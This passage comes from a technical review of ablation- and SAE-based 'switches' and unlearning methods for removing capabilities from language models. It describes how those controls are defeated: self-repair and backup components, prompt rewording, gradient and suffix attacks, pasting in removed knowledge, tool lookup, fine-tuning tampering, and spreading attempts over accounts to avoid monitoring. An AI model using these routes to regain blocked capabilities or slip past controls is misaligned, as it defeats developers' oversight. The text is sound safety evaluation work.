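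A toy model shows how the two responses differ. Let y = x + f, where y is an output, x is one component's contribution to it, and f is a later component's response. Under erasure, f = −x, so y is zero with or without x. Under self-repair, f is zero while x is present and takes x's original value when x is missing. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both cases, but x has no net influence under erasure and normally produces the whole output under self-repair. A developer who discarded every component whose ablation had no effect would therefore be right under erasure but make a serious mistake under self-repair.

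Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3 through self-repair. Researchers found self-repair for many late heads across several model families, but it was partial and very noisy. For the same head, the model made up almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others.

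Some self-repair occurs without any component responding to the ablation. Before computing its final scores, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling recovers about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The rescaling is often strongest when researchers set the head's output to zero, and in one case it raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been increasing that logit.

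The other mechanism they studied is anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds with −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often produced much of this repair, but which ones did so varied with the text. After the researchers ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron in the last layer was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A developer who found and removed the repairing neurons on one set of prompts could therefore find different neurons making the repair on another set.

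### Every ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely. On their account, later components respond to an earlier one in fixed proportion, in the intact model as well as the damaged one. An ablation therefore releases an opposing influence that was already there rather than triggering a new response.

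They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Every statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the total margin between right and wrong answers.

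To compare interventions on the core, they put them all on one scale. If a is a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ is its activation on the partner, then

m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

and forcing the neuron to a value v is a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between the two activations, where it no longer indicates which statement the model is reading. A dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's activation.

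In an invented pair of statements, the neuron has activations of 5 on the first and 1 on the second, so m = 3 and, for the first statement, Δ = −4. Setting the neuron to 3 is a neutral dose of 0, and setting it to 1 is a dose of −1, which corresponds to the opposite answer. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a dose of 2(3 − 0)/(−4) = −1.5, which goes past the opposite answer. When the input is the second statement, Δ is +4 and the same ablation is a dose of +1.5, which strengthens the neuron's original signal. The same setting can therefore work against the right answer on one statement and in favour of it on the other.

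Replacing the activation with an average is safer on the whole but can fail on individual pairs. Suppose the average over all the statements is 3, and on another pair the neuron has activations of 2.2 and 1.8. Then m = 2 and Δ = −0.4, so replacing the activation with the average gives a dose of 2(2 − 3)/(−0.4) = 5. When the two activations are close together, even a small change is large relative to their difference.

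The law itself describes how a later component responds to the dose:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the component's contribution to the right answer when the core is at dose λ. The researchers measured it by holding the core at that dose, swapping the component's activation for its value on the partner statement, and recording how much of the margin disappeared. "Own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is a fixed gain. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. One with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

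One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B promotes the word "wrong". On true statements, it worked against the right answer by 1.42 logits in the intact model (λ = +1) and supported it by 0.47 when the core's signal was reversed (λ = −1). A straight line through these points has intercept own ≈ −0.47 and slope γ ≈ −0.95. Anyone who compared only the intact and ablated models would think that the neuron had begun to compensate for the ablation, when it may have been following the same line throughout.

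Within the range tested, there is good evidence that later components respond linearly to the dose. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to the responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1, and it predicted the responses at +0.5 and −0.5 to within a median of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on when the core failed would have produced a step. Of 81 later directions, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. γ tended to be larger in magnitude where the direction the core writes to matched the directions the later component reads from. That match can be computed from the weights alone, so a developer might be able to list likely counterweights before ablating anything.

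The claim to explain self-repair in general goes beyond the evidence. The main experiments cover one true/false task, measured at a single answer token, in models that are small by current standards. The researchers chose directions associated with recognisable words for truth and falsity. They certify the law only for doses between −1 and +1, because responses level off beyond full reversal. Negative clamping, which changed the biology answers that zero ablation had left unchanged, may well fall outside that range.

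Even completely reversing the core, the one or two most important neurons, made a poor switch. Nearly half of the margin remained, so all four models still favoured the right answer on both true and false statements.

### Finding the backups

If the backups do little in the intact model, it makes sense to look for them after removing the main components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a procedure called CoAx. This team, which is not the one that studied tool calls in Qwen3-8B, developed CoAx on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attention heads that copy the right name and eight backups.

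The table gives the loss in the margin between the right name and the wrong one, which was 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Sum of losses when removed one at a time | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group does little because the other is still there. Removing all eleven heads together does about twice as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

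More careful measurement of the intact model won't always solve this. Gong and colleagues prove it with a small example, in which a backup b affects the output z through

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w

Here w is the contribution that produces the behaviour, z₀ is the rest of the output, and q is 1 while the main components are present and 0 when they are gone. In the intact model, q = 1 and b drops out of the formula, so ablating b does nothing and its gradient is zero. Both measurements would be the same for a component that never affects the output. But when q = 0, the whole behaviour depends on b.

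CoAx therefore compares each candidate's effect in two conditions:

1. Ablate each candidate u on its own and measure how far the model's output scores move.
2. Ablate the main set S all at once, and use the result as a new baseline.
3. Ablate each candidate in addition to S and measure how far the scores move from that baseline.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

In symbols, the ranking score is

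growth(u) = size(effect of u after S is removed) − size(effect of u alone)

The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in the output scores, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. A shift that raises every score equally doesn't count, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. With n candidates, the procedure needs about 2n runs over the test prompts and no training. For the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, it took six minutes on one GPU.

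On GPT-2 small, CoAx ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Measuring effects only after the removal gave 76%, so comparing the two conditions improved the ranking considerably. The top of the list was less accurate. Only four of the first eight heads were known backups, though the other four may also have helped compensate. When the researchers removed the main heads and kept CoAx's top eight from compensating by holding them at their normal outputs, the margin fell by another 0.90.

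The ranking depends on starting with the right components. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, CoAx was no better than chance at finding the backups. Adding four irrelevant heads to the correct three lowered its success rate to 74%. A developer whose first list of coding or tool-calling features is partly wrong will probably get a less accurate list of backups.

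One of their checks also bears on the dispute over what self-repair is. When they weakened the main heads in four equal steps, the average loss from ablating a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict. However, the backups as a group already supported the right name in the intact model, so "released opposition" is an awkward description of them. A fixed, graded response fits both experiments better than a dormant spare or a brake.

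The evidence for CoAx is weaker outside this circuit. Across four types of mechanism in GPT-2 small, the correlation between its ranking and how much repair each head contributed averaged 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads it chose damaged performance on a pattern-copying task more than removing random heads did, but in three of those models, removing the next most obvious heads did even more damage.

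### Repair in larger models

Self-repair may matter less in larger models, though the backups may be harder to list. In experiments on the same name task, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the response to an ablation into parts:

harm = deficit − released suppression − backup response − normalisation

The deficit is the contribution the ablation removes, and the harm is the loss that reaches the output. Released suppression comes from heads that normally lower the correct name's score and now lower it less. The researchers compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, at a deficit of 0.5 logits. In the smallest, with 410 million parameters, the responses restored 0.55 logits, so the output ended slightly better than it began. In the largest, with 12 billion, the harm was 0.38 logits.

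This is mildly encouraging for ablation, since commercial models are much larger still. But the largest Pythia model still had backups. When the researchers held the responding heads at their normal outputs, the harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, at a deficit of about 0.85. The response was also spread across more heads, with 34 needed to supply at least 90% of the positive response in the 12-billion-parameter model, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. A switch that had to remove 34 backups would have many more chances to damage something else than a switch that had to remove one.

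### Recovery while the model is writing

All the repair described so far happens within the computation of a single token. A model can also recover over many tokens, by processing the text it has already generated and starting again. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by asking ordinary "explain how" questions while steering the model towards an unrelated SAE feature on every token. In one case they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability and steered it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sound explanation of probability while the steering continued.

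Another language model divided each response into attempts and scored them. Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% of all responses the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses any return to the subject without one.

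To find features behind the restarts, the researchers then compared the model's activations on answers paired with the right question and with the wrong one, and found 26 features that differed. Zeroing these features reduced responses with multiple attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity didn't reduce recoveries. So the 26 features contribute to the restarts, but most restarts still happen when they are zeroed.

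Much of the effect seems to come from the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the opening of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and those restarts nearly always improved the answer. A steered model given the same questions restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and those restarts improved the answer about half the time. This suggests that the model can detect the problem from the text alone, without a separate internal signal. It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. Text that followed a natural correction kept the steered model on topic better than an equally long on-topic passage did.

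The steering in these experiments distracted the model but did not block its ability to answer the question. The result is most relevant to switches that steer a model away from an action, as the tool-calling vectors did. An agent under such a switch may notice that it hasn't done what the user asked and try again, and a long task gives it many chances to do so. If each recovery meant a forbidden call, a recovery rate of 3.8% per response would be a serious failure of the switch. Instructing the model to stop and correct itself if it went off topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

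### Removing the backups too

If a capability survives a first ablation, a developer can look for the backups and remove them too. Sometimes ablating a small group of features removes most of the capability. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that ablating nine SAE features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on one in-context task, which the model had to infer from its prompt. Ablating nine random features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6%, so the effect was largely specific to the chosen features. However, 18.4% accuracy would still be a substantial remnant of the capability if the ablation were used as a deployment switch.

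The side effects look worse on the name task. Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads along with eight others chosen in different ways. They measured how often the model still got the name right and how much its predictions changed on unrelated text, where zero means no change.

| Eight heads removed with the main three | Names right | Change on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Known backups | 71.4% | 0.09 |
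| CoAx, ranks 1 to 8 | 77.9% | 0.14 |
| CoAx, ranks 9 to 16 | 55.2% | 0.86 |
| Chosen by gradients in the intact model | 18.0% | 0.47 |

Removing all eleven known name-copying heads, main and backup, left the model right on most prompts. The two choices that suppressed the behaviour more also changed unrelated predictions at least three times as much as CoAx's top eight did. The researchers were trying to reproduce the effect of removing the known backups rather than build a switch, so a search aimed at suppression might find a better compromise. But in the coding experiments, eliminating the last few successes also sharply reduced one model's maths score.

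The obvious procedure is to repeat the search, adding the strongest backups to the removed set each time. CoAx allows this and can reuse its measurements of the intact model. Stopping when no remaining candidate's effect has grown is unsafe, because either of two backups may be able to replace the main components on its own. Once the main components are removed, ablating either backup has no effect because the other still works. Neither one's effect has grown, so the search ends without removing either.

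Testing candidates in pairs would expose these two, but the number of tests grows quickly. The 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs, and testing them all would still miss a set of three backups that can each do the job. SAE dictionaries may contain millions of features, so a developer would have to shortlist candidates before running any scan, and could easily leave out a backup that shows little activity in the intact model.

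A better stopping rule depends on tests of the capability itself. Before the first removal, the developer should set a limit on the loss of other abilities. After each round, testers should try hard to bring the capability back on inputs not used in the search, and measure the other abilities again. The search succeeds only if those attempts fail while the losses remain within the limit. If the losses reach the limit first, the developer should abandon the switch, because other abilities depend too heavily on the components that still support the capability.

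## Recovery through prompts and tools when the weights are fixed

Someone with query access can't undo an ablation, but they control the model's input. They can phrase a task so that the switch doesn't take effect, put the missing knowledge into the prompt, or connect the model to a tool that fetches it, all without knowing how the switch works.

### When the feature stays silent

Conditional clamping and zero ablation change nothing where the chosen feature is inactive, so if a task is presented in a form that doesn't activate the feature, the model runs exactly as it would without the switch. Constant steering avoids this problem, but it also alters the activations on every other task.

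The usual selection rules probably make the chosen features more likely to be inactive, because they discard features that are often active on ordinary text, and those left tend to be rare. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examined rare features in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features and set the rest to zero. When a feature was active on a text, it was also active on a paraphrase of that text 69.0% of the time, or 75.5% after a repair to the SAE. Before the repair, it was active on a paraphrase of a different text 45.2% of the time.

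A developer could let any one of several features trigger the switch, but false alarms would become more common. With five independent features at the unrepaired rates, all five would miss only 0.3% of paraphrases, while at least one would be active on 95% of unrelated texts.

Larger changes to a prompt seem to affect features more. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found that features for whether a question is answerable were not sensitive to five small variations in the prompt template. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that adding context or a format wrapper changed the set of active features more than two kinds of local edit did. An agent's requests include tool descriptions, earlier results and a customer's own formatting, so features chosen on short exam questions may behave differently in those requests.

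The effectiveness of methods that edit weights also depends on the format of the question. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested models that had supposedly forgotten facts about 200 famous people. The attack was deliberately weak, using only plain questions in different formats. Training a model to answer "I don't know" cut the probability of the right answer by 58% on direct questions, which resembled the training data, but by only 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 5% on multiple choice.

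Another method, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, cut the probability of the unwanted answer by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions but by only 20% on multiple choice. A multiple-choice answer is just a letter such as A, which the training had never made less likely. For the same reason, a developer who picks coding features using requests for new functions should also test the switch on bug fixes, translation between programming languages and pseudocode.

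*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains the one fairly direct test of reworded prompts against SAE steering in a language model. Wang, Li and colleagues disguised hacking questions in four ways, including role play and obfuscation, and tested them on versions of gemma-2-2b-it. Their own method, which uses SAE features to guide changes to the weights, leaked 13.59% less than steering a single SAE feature and 2.83% less than RMU, a weight-editing method that scrambles activations on dangerous text. SAE steering was therefore the weakest of the three. But their method already did better on undisguised questions, so the disguises may account for only part of the gap.

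### The conditional clamping study

Khoriaty and colleagues tried to improve on the earlier Gemma experiments by making the clamp act less often. They used gemma-2-2b, a model without instruction training, and an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 7. They discarded features that fired on more than roughly 0.01% of tokens in harmless biology texts, then ranked the rest by how often they fired on dangerous biology texts.

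The first method, Clamp Prime, set each of the top five features to −300 whenever its activation exceeded a small threshold. The second, Refusal Clamp, set a feature labelled as refusal to −500 whenever the activation of any of the top ten features exceeded 0.05.

To compare methods, they combined forgetting and retention into one score. For each test, retention is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

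R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25)

with limits that keep R between about zero and one. The 0.25 is the score from guessing among four options. The combined score, which they call alignment, is

alignment = R_harmless × (1 − R_harmful)

A perfect switch would score 1, and an unmodified model scores 0. The harmful test was the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, and the harmless test had 725 questions on history, geography, human ageing and computer science. The table shows the best setting for each method.

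| Method | Hazardous biology | Harmless subjects | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp has the highest alignment score, but only because the formula gives slightly more weight to its extra forgetting than to the knowledge it lost. A developer who cared more about preserving knowledge of harmless subjects would choose RMU. Khoriaty and colleagues also point out a flaw in the comparison. They chose their features by contrasting dangerous biology with safe biology, but trained RMU to preserve only Wikipedia text, which may have led it to treat all biology as dangerous. They expect this to inflate their method's score slightly on subjects that touch on biology.

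The ten triggers are a strange set for detecting weapons knowledge. Their labels mostly concern viral infections and epidemics, but they also include cybersecurity threats, mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic, and health rules for public spaces. Harmless questions about public health could easily set off the switch, and the four harmless subjects would hardly reveal this problem. A dangerous question that has little to do with these topics might not set it off.

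For the adversarial test, the researchers picked one biology question that the unmodified model always answered correctly. They then ran an automated search for a 32-token suffix that would draw out the answer, with 32 tries in each of 200 rounds. The search steered the unmodified model towards relevant text, but the RMU and Refusal Clamp models kept producing gibberish.

Khoriaty and colleagues took their failure to break RMU as a sign that their attack was too weak or of the wrong kind, not as proof of robustness, because other researchers had already broken established unlearning methods with enough computing power. They call for longer searches and more questions. The attack also kept the question's original wording, so the trigger features probably stayed active throughout. Rewording the question would have tested the switch's more obvious weakness.

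If the refusal feature is labeled correctly, pushing it far below zero should make refusals less likely. The model instead produced gibberish, which suggests that the clamp works by disrupting the model, as random directions did in one of the earlier Gemma experiments.

### Purpose-built attacks

The closest direct measurements of strong attacks on SAE-based removal come from image generators. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) removed 20 kinds of object, such as bears and sandwiches, from Stable Diffusion. They used two kinds of attack to compare SAeUron, an earlier method that may need several features for one object, with their own SAEmnesia, which trains the SAE to concentrate each object in a single feature. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran the same two kinds of attack on a third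 method, SAEParate.

The table gives removal accuracy, the percentage of images in which a classifier does not detect the removed object even though it was requested in the prompt.

| Method | Before gradient attack | After | Before black-box attack | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 83.7 | 34.2 | 82.0 | 79.5 |
| SAEmnesia | 97.6 | 57.5 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| SAEParate | 94.9 | 49.7 | 93.6 | 92.8 |

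The large drops came from the gradient attack, which uses the model's internal calculations to optimise a prompt. This requires access to the weights, which an ordinary customer doesn't have. The black-box attack works without that access, and it recovered at most 2.5 points.

However, the gradient attack changed only the prompt. It was limited to five extra tokens and 40 rounds of optimisation, and against SAEmnesia it raised the share of images showing the forbidden object from 2.4% to 42.5%. Prompts that defeat the switch therefore exist, and a customer with query access lacks only an efficient way to find them. If the underlying model is public, an attacker could search for such prompts on a private copy and then try them on the hosted service.

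Even without an attack, removal accuracy fell from 86.2% to 81.3% when Kim and colleagues replaced their standard prompts with paraphrases, synonyms and descriptions of a style. This drop was larger than the one caused by the black-box attack, but they measured it on the harder task of removing one object in one style. Image generators are also a limited guide to agents, because drawing a bear is much easier to detect and block than writing code.

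Most of the evidence on prompt attacks against language models concerns changes to the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) let an attacker alter only the prompt and had the model choose its most likely token at every step. This recovered about twice as much supposedly forgotten knowledge as an existing test based on random sampling. The result is a reason to distrust scores of zero from a single fixed prompt, like those in the coding experiments.

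In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), prompt attacks, jailbreaks and five worked examples recovered practically nothing from a version of Yi-6B whose score on the forgotten material had fallen from 78.9 to zero. But the paper says this model had undergone catastrophic forgetting, so the result is poor evidence that a selective switch could resist the same attacks.

Li and colleagues tested ARIA, which replaces an answer when an SAE-based detector recognises the topic, against three attacks and reported that forgetting changed by less than 1%. The attacks targeted the model's weights and decoding, and did not search for inputs that the detector misses.

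### Supplying the missing knowledge

Even a perfect removal can fail if the user puts the knowledge back. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, named this problem after the process it reverses. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning and q a question about the removed subject, a user looks for some added context that makes

M̂(context + q) ≈ M(q)

Language models can learn a task from a description in the prompt, so the prompt doesn't have to contain the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model has learned that a cat has certain ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger, the model still has "cat", "big" and "striped" because they have other uses, and a user can recombine them in one sentence. Removing those concepts too would damage the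 model's knowledge of zebras.

The argument holds even for a model that never saw a tiger in training, so a better unlearning method cannot overcome it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will still have to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they note that filters have limits too.

Supplying the missing knowledge is most dangerous when a short, easily found hint lets the model do long and difficult work. Users who must supply nearly all of the knowledge don't need the model. The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, so it doesn't show how often a short hint is enough.

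*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) unlearned 20 well-known algorithms in three models and then asked the models to solve problems that called for them. Without hints, 11 of the algorithms were recovered by at least one model and nine by none. Harder algorithms were less likely to be recovered. The models used explicit guidance in the prompt effectively, and in some cases they succeeded where the original model, before unlearning, almost never had.

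The paper acknowledges that some of the unaided successes may reflect incomplete unlearning. For a coding switch, this makes little practical difference. However, the experiment removed particular algorithms and left general programming ability alone. A model that could no longer write valid code would be much harder to help with a hint.

Developers can't simply train models to ignore information in the prompt, because a customer who pastes in a document will usually want the model to use it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) studies how unlearning affects a model's ability to use forgotten knowledge when the prompt provides it.

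Feature clamping might work better than deleting stored knowledge when a user pastes an explanation of the missing material into the prompt. A clamp acts wherever its trigger is active, which could include the tokens of the explanation, so it might stop the model from using that text. None of these studies tested this. The clamp would fail if the explanation used terms that did not activate the trigger, and *UnUnlearning* considers a user who describes a forbidden concept under another name.

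### Looking it up with a tool

An agent with a search tool can look up the missing knowledge. Chen, Liu and colleagues call this tool-mediated recovery in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026). Their attacker is a company that builds an agent around a released model and chooses its prompts and tools. The company doesn't change the weights, but it has more control than a user of a finished product.

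They used standard unlearning methods to try to remove facts about famous people from three Qwen models. They then asked the models about those facts, with and without tools for searching the web and a local database. The score is the percentage of the reference answer's words that appear in the response in the right order. These are the results for one unlearning method, negative preference optimisation, along with the remedy described below.

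| Model | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Original, tools | Unlearned, tools | Remedy, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 33.8 |

With tools, every unlearned model scored higher than its original version had without them. Without tools, unlearning cut the 8-billion-parameter model's score by more than half, but when both versions had tools, their scores differed by less than a point. The gain came from the tools rather than the agent software. With its tools disabled, the unlearned 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 in the same loop, barely above its score outside the loop.

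The remedy, agentic tool unlearning, adds a second stage of training. The model practises with simulated tools while another language model grades its whole sequence of actions. The trained model gains one point for a safe refusal, loses half a point if it searches for the forbidden material and loses two points if it reveals it. Separate tasks reward correct answers and ordinary tool use, so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

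This removed most of the benefit of tools for the forgotten facts. It also worked when the researchers substituted different search tools of the same type, where the 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.7. That model's score on related facts it was supposed to keep fell moderately, from 60.6 to 55.8.

The remedy trains the model not to search or read about certain subjects, though it still can. Chen and colleagues tested five instructions that forced the agent to use its tools. The most effective one raised the treated model's score from 47.5 to 59.6. The model that had only the first stage of unlearning reached 89.9 under the same instruction. The training helps, but a determined deployer can still partly bypass it.

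Whether such recovery matters depends on why the developer removed the knowledge. If the goal was to stop a model from reproducing a copyrighted book, an agent that finds the passage and repeats it defeats the purpose. A developer may instead have wanted to keep dangerous information from a user, but that user could often have run the same search. The model would then help by finding the right source, understanding it and applying it, which these experiments on short factual answers don't measure.

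### Blocking one route of several

Ablating features is unlikely to keep knowledge from an agent that can still search for it. The developer can turn off search only if they control the software that runs the agent, and even then a user can paste in a document that contains the knowledge.

Even when a switch suppresses tool calls, the model may still write the command in another format or in prose. If the agent keeps a tool that can run programs, it may also be able to perform a blocked action by writing a script.

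Blocking an agent from writing code may still leave it able to run programs it finds online. A developer therefore has to list every way of reaching the forbidden outcome and test the switch with the agent's actual tools connected. Testing the model alone can miss most of the capability that tools restore, as it did with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Watching the attacker

A company that hosts its own model can see every prompt, limit how fast customers send requests, look for signs of an attack and close accounts. These defenses work well against automated searches. The suffix attack on the clamped Gemma model made 6,400 tries on a single question, and thousands of nearly identical prompts are easy to notice.

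Limits on repeated attempts are useful even when the leak rate is low. With SAEmnesia, the forbidden object still appeared in 3% of images after the black-box attack. If attempts were independent, 23 of them would give an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since some objects may leak often and others never, but the estimate shows that an attacker with unlimited attempts might not need many.

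Monitoring is much less effective when an attack resembles normal use. Changing a question's format, pasting in a textbook chapter or asking for a web search may take only one prompt, and honest customers do these things all the time. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts or pool the outputs. A rewording that evades the switch's trigger features may also evade a filter that checks for the same words.

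Tools give the company hosting a model more to inspect, such as search results, which have to pass back through the model even if the customer runs the search. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their training with restrictions on tools and with monitors that catch an agent seeking forbidden material before it answers. These are sensible additions for a hosted service, but if the deployer runs a downloaded copy, as in their scenario, the developer can't monitor or limit requests.

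## Recovery when the weights can be changed

Someone who can change a model's weights can attack a switch directly instead of searching for a prompt that gets past it. Customers of a fine-tuning service can change the weights only through the training data they choose. Anyone who downloads the model can change them freely. The developer can too, and can also undo a switch by accident during a routine update.

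### A customer with a fine-tuning service

A company that offers fine-tuning still runs the model, so it can keep an ablation in place that the customer cannot remove. But fine-tuning changes the underlying weights, and if the ablation is on during training, the training rewards any way of doing the task that avoids the ablated features. Turning the ablation off during training and restoring it afterwards would remove that pressure, but there appears to be no published test of either arrangement.

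There is much more evidence on unlearning, which changes the weights themselves. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model from each method as unlearning progressed and added one released by other researchers, for a total of 65 models.

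They attacked each model in eleven ways. Five attacks used prompts: two searched for effective strings using the model's gradients, one searched for strings to which the model assigned high probability, one had another language model propose them, and one was written by hand. The other six tampered with the model. Two disturbed its activations, one pruned 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text or biology papers. Each attack had to work on any question, so that success would reflect recovered knowledge rather than a forced answer.

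To compare the methods before any attack, they calculated

unlearning score = (drop in hazardous biology − drop in general ability) / (original hazardous score − score from guessing)

A perfect method would score 1. The table shows the best version from each method, with accuracy on the hazardous biology questions in WMDP.

| Method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
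|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

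Every method failed against at least one attack. Prompts recovered at most 14 points, while tampering recovered more than 30 from every method except TAR, which trains the model against a simulated fine-tuning attacker. TAR's resistance is of little use because the model often had trouble writing fluent text. PB&J is the closest of the eight methods to feature ablation, since it learns projections of the activations that lower performance on the forbidden subject and little else. It kept general ability almost intact, but tampering restored most of the hazardous knowledge.

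The attacks needed very little training. Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning used at most 16 steps (weight updates) and 128 examples, but some runs in their appendix used 25 or 50 steps and 400 examples. This discrepancy doesn't affect their most striking result, in which a single step on 64 examples from non-hazardous biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

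A company that offers fine-tuning therefore can't protect a switch by screening customers' data for dangerous material. It would have to test each fine-tuned model for the blocked capability before letting the customer use it.

### Using tampering to bound prompt attacks

Che and colleagues argue that tampering tests are also useful for models whose weights stay private. A tester who tries many prompts learns only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst result so far. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which gives them more power over it than any customer will have. If fine-tuning always recovers at least as much of a removed capability as prompts do, the amount it recovers is an upper limit on what an unforeseen prompt could recover.

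For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that the researchers defending the models had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

That is a good record for a cautious estimate, but a bound shouldn't fail at all. It failed more often against the unfamiliar attack, which is the kind it is supposed to cover. In a separate test on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, it also generally failed against an attack spread over several turns of conversation. Even in the table above, the best prompt attack on the unmodified model reached 75%, compared with 71% for tampering. The 65 models aren't independent evidence, since they all derive from one model and most are stages of the same few training runs. Success on the WMDP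 questions also poorly predicted performance on a different biology test from the Institute.

A bound obtained by fine-tuning on a small amount of data doesn't cover knowledge that a user pastes into the prompt or an agent looks up. With a runtime ablation, the tester must leave the ablation running throughout the attack, because deleting it would restore the original model.

Tampering tests are still worth running. The fine-tuning attacks needed dozens of passes through the model at most, while most of the automated prompt searches needed thousands. Adding tampering results to prompt results also improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison.

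### Someone who downloads the weights

Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out an ablation that runs as extra code, even if the developer publishes that code with them.

In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain why nothing else would protect the capability. They distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant to suppress it, and they class SAE editing as suppression. Removal has to change the weights, where the model stores what it has learned, and a runtime ablation leaves them all unchanged.

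Writing some ablations into the weights is easy. To project out a direction v of length one, a developer can replace each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = W − v·(vᵀW)

so that the matrix no longer writes anything along v. A conditional clamp is harder to convert, because it depends on the input, and the developer would probably have to train the model to imitate it.

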